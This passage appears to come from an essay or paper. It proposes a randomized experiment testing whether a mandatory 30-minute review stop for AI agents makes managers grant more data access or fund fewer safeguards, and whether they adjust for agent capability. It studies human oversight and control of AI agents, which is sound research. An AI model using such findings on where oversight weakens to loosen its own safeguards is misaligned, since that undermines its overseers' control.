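An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would describe an agent to managers and ask which data it should be able to reach and which safeguards they would pay for. Half the managers, chosen at random, would read that the agent must stop for review every 30 minutes, and the rest would read the same description without the limit. If the first group allowed more access or chose to pay for fewer safeguards, the limit would have made them less cautious.

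The researchers could also vary how much the agent does between stops. They could tell some managers that it completes two hours of human work in each half hour, and others that it completes 100 hours. If both groups cut the same safeguards, they would be responding to the length of the limit and ignoring how much work it allows. If the second group kept more safeguards, managers would evidently be adjusting for more capable agents, at least when told how much the agents can do.
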